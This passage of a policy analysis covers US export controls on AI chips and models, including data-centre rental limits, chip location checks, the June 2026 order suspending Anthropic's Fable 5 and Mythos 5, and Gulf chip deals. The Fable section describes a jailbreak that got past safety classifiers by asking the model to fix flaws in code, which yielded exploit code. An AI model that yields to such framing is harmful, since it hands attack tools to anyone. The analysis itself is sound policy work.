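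A Chinese developer can still do serious work below the limit. With 757 H100s, DeepSeek would need about five months to train V3 instead of two. That pace is too slow for the largest current models but fast enough for many smaller ones and for a good deal of research.

An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting chips between buildings, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A developer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers appears to stay within the limit at each, though it would have trouble using them all for a single training run.

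The control continues after delivery. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit a year after it opens, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. US export law normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this *de minimis* exemption does not apply here. The rule therefore still covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

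Chinese companies can still use any number of chips for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the next video or product to show a user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters most to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems. It is also hard to police, because the same chips could train a chatbot overnight.

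Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

The country control requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

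The rule also requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and it leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer is from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own chips made abroad through an intermediary, as Huawei did at TSMC.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, country caps and control on model weights. Under the new rule, exports to most countries need no licence unless the chips are for a Chinese user or a Chinese-owned company, but the rule's list of countries under suspicion includes Southeast Asia's main data-centre markets.

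### A data centre in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has attracted many data centres. Suppose a company there orders 20 GB200 NVL72 racks. Its customers are a Malaysian bank, a Japanese carmaker and the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer.

If the company is Malaysian, the exporter needs a licence for all 20 racks because they are going to Malaysia, and would need one even if the bank were the only customer. Among the customers, the developer's subsidiary counts towards the limit because its parent is Chinese, but the bank and the carmaker do not.

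| Owner | Chinese customers' use | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | None | Yes | No |
| Malaysian | 4 racks for an AI developer | Yes | No |
| Malaysian | 5 racks for an AI developer | Yes | Yes |
| American | 4 racks for an AI developer | No, but the exporter must report | No |
| American | 5 racks for an AI developer | No, but the exporter must report | Yes |
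| American | 10 racks for a retailer's recommender system | No, but the exporter must report | No |

If the developer takes four racks and a second Chinese company then asks for one, the operator may need a licence. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, in which case the five racks would require a licence. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers' racks together.

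The company might put three racks for the developer in Johor and three more in Indonesia. If the two sites share work over a network, their racks are counted together as six. If the carmaker leaves and the developer takes over its racks, that is a change of use, and the operator needs a licence beforehand.

A Malaysian owner that keeps its Chinese customers to four racks is also less secure than the table suggests, because it still needs the country licence, and officials reviewing that licence can ask who the customers are. An American owner doesn't go through that review, so staying under the limit protects it better.

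### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency. Washington barred ByteDance from owning a B200 in Johor but let it use thousands there to train the same models. BIS argues that such models could help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and none of those uses depends on who owns the chip. Anyone who accepts the controls on shipments therefore has little reason to exempt rentals on this scale.

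People who prefer renting chips to foreign customers over selling them, as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim do, have a good objection to the rule. If it pushes Chinese developers from rented chips to smuggled ones, the United States loses both the revenue and the ability to cut off their access. Case-by-case licensing could avoid this by allowing supervised rentals, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

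Compliance will also cost money, because the rule expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and an intermediary can hide the real user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data centre in Johor. The threshold keeps the burden off small rentals, though. Five GB200 racks cost roughly $15 million, and a provider would normally investigate a customer who wanted that much equipment.

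Enforcement is a bigger problem. BIS had a record backlog of licence applications in 2025, and it now has to review chip exports to five more countries and find out what data centres around the world are doing with chips they already have. It will depend on other governments for much of this, and Malaysia has given some help. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that within a week of the rule taking effect, Malaysia was advising data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies blacklisted by the United States, including Megaspeed. But it is much easier to check a list of names than to find out who owns every large customer.

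Smugglers can also move to other countries, as they did after 2023. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports that they were already doing so in December, while a shortage of chips threatened to slow AI development in China. The shortage suggests that the rule and Nvidia's caution had some effect, but part of that effect may be temporary because smugglers are turning to Europe. BIS would find it much harder politically to put Germany or the Netherlands on the list than Malaysia.

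Lawyers question how far the rule can reach. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, and the new rule partly keeps that position by regulating the chips rather than the service. This approach works well for future shipments but is less certain for a data centre that bought its chips legally in 2025 and has rented them to a Chinese customer ever since. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of such arrangements "contestable". BIS may not need to win that argument in court, because a data centre that wants Nvidia's next chips has a strong reason to comply anyway.

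Nvidia objects because it would lose business. Before the rule, when ByteDance's plans in Malaysia became public, the company said that export rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design". It also said that controls had already given up the Chinese market and that America "cannot afford to lose all of Asia next", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. Carnegie Endowment expects the Southeast Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) warns that limits on serving Chinese companies could slow Thailand's data-centre plans.

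Chinese suppliers are poorly placed to take that business soon, because Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home. For the same reason, the rule will probably not increase Huawei's output much, even if it sends Chinese developers back to Huawei. American cloud companies may gain, since they can import chips into Malaysia without the licence that a local competitor needs. That advantage could annoy the governments Washington wants to win over, particularly those that want their own data centres.

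### Checking where a chip is

A more direct way to detect diversion is to check where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

A server in Singapore could check whether a chip is in Johor by timing its reply. A reply from Johor should take only a few milliseconds, while one from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip cannot pass as a nearby one unless someone steals its cryptographic key. However, a slow network can make a chip in Johor appear to have been moved, and a smuggled chip may never reply. In that case, the check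 would show that the chip was missing, but not where it had gone.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require restricted chips to have some form of location check and exporters to report signs of diversion. It was still a bill when Chatham House discussed it in 2026. Nvidia announced optional monitoring software in December 2025, but smugglers have no reason to install it. Compulsory checks could reduce sales, since China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked.

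Location checks would not prevent rentals, because a chip rented to ByteDance in Johor is where it is supposed to be. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, addresses rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the Act would give BIS power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. BIS could then control the use of a chip without relying on its movement. This would matter most inside the United States, where a Chinese company can rent chips that the November rule does not cover because nobody has exported them.

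Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies would also need to check their customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions under the bill. The Senate had its own version, S. 3519, and in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed the act as pending legislation.

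## Controlling who uses American AI models

Most foreigners who use American AI send prompts to a model in a data centre run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, without buying or renting chips themselves. Until June 2026 the US government had never used export controls to cut off a commercial model that the public was already using.

A model is harder to control than a chip because users can receive either its weights or only the answers it produces. The weights are the file of parameters that makes up the model, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and send customers only answers. A control on weights does not affect people who receive only answers, yet a single answer may contain what the government most wants to withhold, such as working code for a cyberattack.

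### The control on weights

For AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted only weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That threshold is about 16 times the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and 30 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Thirty thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would take a little over three months to perform that many operations.

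The control had wide exemptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Restricting a model does little when anyone can download a better one, but this rule meant that each strong open-weight release, including a Chinese one, could exempt more American models. A developer could also avoid the control by publishing its model's weights for anyone to download, including in China. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send closed weights to most of the world without a licence, though BIS set security conditions for storing the most advanced ones abroad.

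BIS stopped enforcing the control in May 2025, along with the rest of the rule. In November 2026 it deleted the entry for model weights from the control list, as Morrison Foerster reported, and did not replace it. Between those dates, the Commerce Department tried a much broader measure.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

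Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found one. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior officials on 11 June. At 1:15 the next afternoon, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At 5:21 the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

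In export law, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they live in the United States. The order therefore applied to some of Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

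### Why the government acted, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In public, officials talked more about the jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not find out the reason for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with it.

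Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave other models the same task, and all of them could write the same exploit, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not deny China anything described in the Amazon report.

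Both sides agreed that the underlying model was dangerous. An administration official said no other model on the market had reached its level, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave users that ability or only help with routine work that weaker models could already do.

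Anthropic has the better case on the published evidence. The Commerce Department's own tests before the release found no significant concerns, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. However, Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself and had a lot of money at stake, and the government may have had intelligence it could not publish.

Anthropic and the government were already in a legal fight. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

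### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Mythos was the less protected model, but its users were known organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

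He withdrew the order completely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for testing them, and to warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks.

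It is still unclear why officials changed their minds. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the diversion risk, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the original and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier only partly explains the decision, and the promises of cooperation may have mattered more.

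Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials grounds they could cite for acting or not acting, though developers have an interest in setting a high threshold for action.

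### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately and require no public comment. According to Just Security, the government does not publish them, and they often precede broader public rules. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later.

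Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

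The second ground fits a worldwide order badly. Commerce would have to argue that customers anywhere might pass their access on to Chinese or Russian intelligence. A customer in Canada can share a password, and a Chinese agency can sign up through a front company. But the same is true of almost any online service, so the argument would let BIS extend a rule about a few countries to every country whenever it chose.

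### Is an answer an export?

The legal case depends on what Commerce is controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of it. The table adds a judgement on each.

| What needs a licence | Who is affected | Legal case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives a copy, including a developer's foreign staff | Strong |
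| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who would receive them | Plausible but untested |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak, given past BIS policy |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case against treating the use of a model as an export. For use by a foreigner in the United States to count as an export, the rules require a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable sees neither its weights nor its code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown noted that in June 2026 the BIS website still carried its old advice that remote computing is not an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

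Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal some of its technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. Most programs reach users as object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Engineers can reverse engineer the source code from it, with much effort, but the rules expressly say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

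Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Instructions for making such a tool might therefore count as technology, and a user who gets them in an answer has certainly received them. On this theory, sending attack code to Moscow would be an export, but translating a recipe would not. However, Lutnick's letter did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. The theory also supports filtering dangerous answers more than banning all foreign users, unless the filters don't work, which is what the dispute over the jailbreak is about.

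A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew it a week later.

When BIS restricted rented chips in November, it attached the licence requirement to the chip, which mostly avoided the question of whether remote use is an export. It could not do the same for a model that runs on chips in Virginia, because only the model's answers leave the country. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for models of concern in a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence, but BIS would still have to show that using one is an export.

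### Government access before release

Ten days before the order, on 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. According to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps them choose. A bank or power company chosen as a partner can then use the model to find and fix its own security weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

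The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models for testing before and after release. The new scheme also gave the government a say in which customers got access first.

On 26 June, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

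Officials completed the scheme's written framework around the end of July but have kept it secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that when the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government withheld all 30 it had found. A list describing them includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and they continued after GPT-5.6 was on general sale.

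### Voluntary review or licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in its August article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in all but name. The executive order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, but in Conner's view the treatment of Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request. An official had also said that any future model above Mythos's level would need to go through the government before release. In October, Conner (2026) added in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

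However, no law requires a company to take part. Just Security notes that a mandatory scheme would need authority from Congress, and predicts that courts would quickly block one that lacked it. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published rule.

That legal freedom is limited in practice. Commerce can quickly send an "is informed" letter, and a company that challenges it in court may lose months of sales and see competitors overtake its model before it wins. With GPT-5.6, the government asked for a delay, knew who the first customers were and later gave its approval, which closely resembles licensing. The process has no published standard, deadline for decisions or way to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called it "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Still, GPT-5.6 is only one release, and the secrecy makes it hard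 to tell how much pressure other developers have faced.

Conner, Rozenshtein and Anthropic accept that the government may need to stop a dangerous model, but they want Congress to write the standards and procedures first.

### How far this resembles non-proliferation

Nuclear export rules and the chip controls both depend largely on the buyer's country. The June order instead separated Americans from everyone else, so a British hospital had no more legal right to use Fable than a Russian spy agency. By then BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, attacked selling China advanced chips while barring Britain from the best American models.

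If the model's safeguards were defective, an export control was the wrong tool for fixing them. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not apply to Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The government could answer that someone can misuse a jailbroken model the same day, while a chip takes months to become useful in a rival's data centre. That difference might justify a broad ban for a short time, but it does not explain why the order exempted Americans.

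Restrictions on AI models have been much shorter than nuclear restrictions, which last for decades. The order on Fable lasted 18 days, GPT-5.6 was in limited release for 12 days, and the voluntary scheme allows the government 30 days of early access. Periods this short can give defenders time to repair software, but they cannot deny China a capability for long. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and many are open-weight.

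The biggest difference from nuclear inspections is the standard of evidence. Nuclear inspectors work from their own measurements and a published threshold. Commerce acted on one company's report, gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, and has never published a finding that the jailbreak exposed any capability that weaker models lack. An emergency may excuse acting on incomplete evidence, but the government should still explain its decision once the emergency is over. Foreign customers had particular reason to want an explanation, because the same administration was asking them to build on American AI.

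## Selling the whole American AI stack to other countries

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users while also taking applications from companies seeking its help to sell American AI abroad. Successful applicants to this export programme offer foreign buyers the American AI stack, a single package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The administration has also negotiated chip deals directly with Gulf governments, and these deals are much larger than anything the programme has produced so far.

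### Why sell a complete package

The White House set out the policy in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. According to the plan's international chapter, other countries will adopt AI whatever Washington does, and will turn to its rivals if the United States doesn't supply them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the plan asked the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies. The same chapter also calls for tighter enforcement of the chip controls.

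Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the same day to put the export plan into effect. The order aims to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. It also aims to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

Bundling addresses a weakness in selling chips alone. A foreign company that buys Nvidia servers can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on them. American firms then earn money from the hardware while Chinese developers gain the users. A package includes an approved model and applications from the start. It may also suit a health ministry that wants a working system but has no engineers to assemble one.

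### What a package must contain

The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program, and the department announced it on the deadline, 21 October 2025. It then consulted industry for several months before inviting proposals on 1 April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium of companies to cover five layers.

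| Layer | Examples | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, networks, cloud services | 51 percent US content expected |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No control from a country of concern |
| Models | General or specialised AI models | Owner at least 51 percent American, with exceptions |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | No control from a country of concern |
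| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms or courts | No control from a country of concern |

US law includes China among its "countries of concern". A consortium cannot have a member, subcontractor or local partner that is based in such a country or has a majority owner from one. A Kenyan installation company with a Chinese majority owner would therefore be ineligible. The rules on hardware are slightly looser. A consortium must disclose any product from a Chinese-controlled supplier, and officials can then decide whether it matters.

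Chinese open-weight models are also excluded, even if an American company hosts them. Other foreign open-weight models are allowed if an American company deploys, secures and supports them. For example, a consortium could build a package around a model from the French developer Mistral.

The biggest supplier in each layer must join the consortium, and an American company without a foreign parent must lead it as the "anchor member". In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion" can provide the models or most of the hardware layer, but only for its own country. Washington can offer this exception to governments that want a domestic AI company at the centre of the project.

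The 51 percent target for hardware is hard to meet because it depends on where companies make the equipment. Suppose a package contains $70 million of servers made in Taiwan and $30 million of American networking and cooling equipment. If none of the servers' value counts as American, the US share is 30 percent. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the call's definition covers manufacturing costs and does not mention design. Commerce can still approve a package that misses the target, and may often have to while most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

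### How officials choose, and what companies gain

The Commerce Secretary consults the State Department, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House science office, then decides whether a package serves the national interest. There is no scoring formula and no limit on how many packages can win. Officials prefer markets where demand already exists and American help could sway a buyer who is also considering Chinese technology. But applicants do not have to name a buyer, and Commerce can approve a package for any market.

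Approval, which Commerce calls designation, puts the package on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* lists three kinds of help: advocacy by officials, faster processing of export licences, and priority access to federal finance. The call for proposals does not guarantee any of them.

Faster licensing helps only where exporters need a licence. Since BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, they have not needed one to ship AI chips to most countries, but they do need one for Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Because BIS is short of staff, moving to the front of the queue could save months on exports to those two countries, but exporters outside the programme could wait longer.

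Federal finance could matter more in poorer countries. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods, and the Development Finance Corporation lends to, invests in and insures projects abroad. A designated consortium gets a priority referral to these agencies, but each agency still applies its own lending rules.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a senior Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, also reports officials' concern that Commerce and State lacked the staff for the work.

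Commerce designated the first 33 packages on 16 November under what it called the American SI Exports Program. It had aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so even the last applicants could have expected an answer by late September. Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

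Salesforce, which sells business software, offers one such package. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the package combines Salesforce's cloud system, data tools from Informatica, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other developers. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so some of these customers might have bought the package without the US government's help.

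Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, and want the government to treat it as economic statecraft. By that standard, the number of packages is a poor measure of success, and it would be better to count the buyers who chose an American supplier because of a loan, a licence or an ambassador's visit.

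The programme appears to have produced no signed sales by early December 2026, three weeks after the first designations, so it is too early to judge whether the packages appeal to buyers. The 78 applications show only that American companies want government support.

Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November for companies that already have a particular deal in mind. They can apply with only the layers the buyer wants.

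### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf deals began with governments that had money and energy and asked specifically for chips. In May 2025 Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Chinese investments to get chips under Biden, leads the project with American partners. It is building the first gigawatt of capacity for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

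Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the country would get the rest. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules more closely with American ones.

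Approvals came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. It approved the same number for Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain was then planning to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, so the approval covered about 6 percent of that total. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* list $20 billion of commercial deals with Saudi Arabia on the same day. Humain also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI.

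The UAE then gained much easier access to AI chips than Saudi Arabia. Since 10 July 2026, its government agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to receive them without a licence, as have G42, G42's subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets no limit on the number of chips. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned companies and government contractors, still need a licence or BIS approval.

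G42 and Core42 have this status only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. The deadline gives Washington some leverage over both companies.

Qatar reached its own agreement in November 2026. The United States promised to approve exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The state AI company, QAI, can receive 100,000, and the other 200,000 must go to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

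| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips discussed | Up to 500,000 a year | Up to 600,000 over three years | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| US approval | No limit for approved users | 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 | Commerce has agreed to authorise the full number |
| Operators | G42 and American companies | Humain and partners such as xAI | QAI and American companies |
| Main security terms | Approved recipients, protection against diversion | Security and reporting conditions | Physical security, checks on customers and remote users |

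The AI Diffusion Rule might also have allowed a deal the size of Qatar's. If the Qatari chips were all B200s, their total processing performance would be almost 14 times what the rule let a country buy under ordinary licences by the end of 2027, but approved operators had separate allowances. QAI's share would have fitted within the 2027 allowance for a national operator, and American cloud companies could have brought in the rest. The Trump administration still divides the chips between a local company and American operators, but it negotiates how many with each country.

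### What the Gulf has received

G42's subsidiary Khazna has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus and is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the milestone on 8 December. The 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. At 1.8 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, they could run about 110,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number the UAE hoped to import in a year.

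The country also has chips elsewhere, including the equivalent of 21,500 A100s that Microsoft said in November 2025 it had installed under earlier licences. It is harder to tell how much of Saudi Arabia's allocation has arrived, because the announcements give the number of chips Humain may buy, not the number in use.

The promised investments are also difficult to verify. BIS's July rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Official American statistics list Japan as the largest direct investor, with about $800 billion, so the BIS figure probably includes pledges or holdings of shares and bonds. Emirati funds would have invested some of this money in American technology anyway, so the chip deals don't account for all of it.

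### How this differs from a commercial sale

A Polish company can normally buy 10,000 B200 chips without a US export licence. It negotiates a price with a supplier, runs the chips itself and makes no commitments to the US government. The United States earns export revenue but has little say over what happens to the chips after the sale.

The Gulf governments offered investment and accepted security conditions to get their chips, and they let American companies run much of the computing capacity. American operators can refuse suspicious customers, and they have their own reasons to obey US law. But if relations deteriorate, the buildings and chips will still be on Gulf territory.

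These deals also reward military cooperation. The July rule cites the UAE's help in countering Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, notes that the rule put the UAE into a favoured group otherwise made up of members of the international export control regimes, such as NATO countries. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in that group. Once chips become part of an alliance, officials may find it harder to withhold them when a partner breaks the rules.

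Like the chip deals, a nuclear cooperation agreement links trade to security promises, but it normally goes before Congress. The chip deals rest on executive decisions, so a future president could tighten or cancel them quickly. This gives Washington flexibility, but it also gives a Gulf government planning a data centre for the 2030s a reason to keep other suppliers available.

### Could the chips still serve China?

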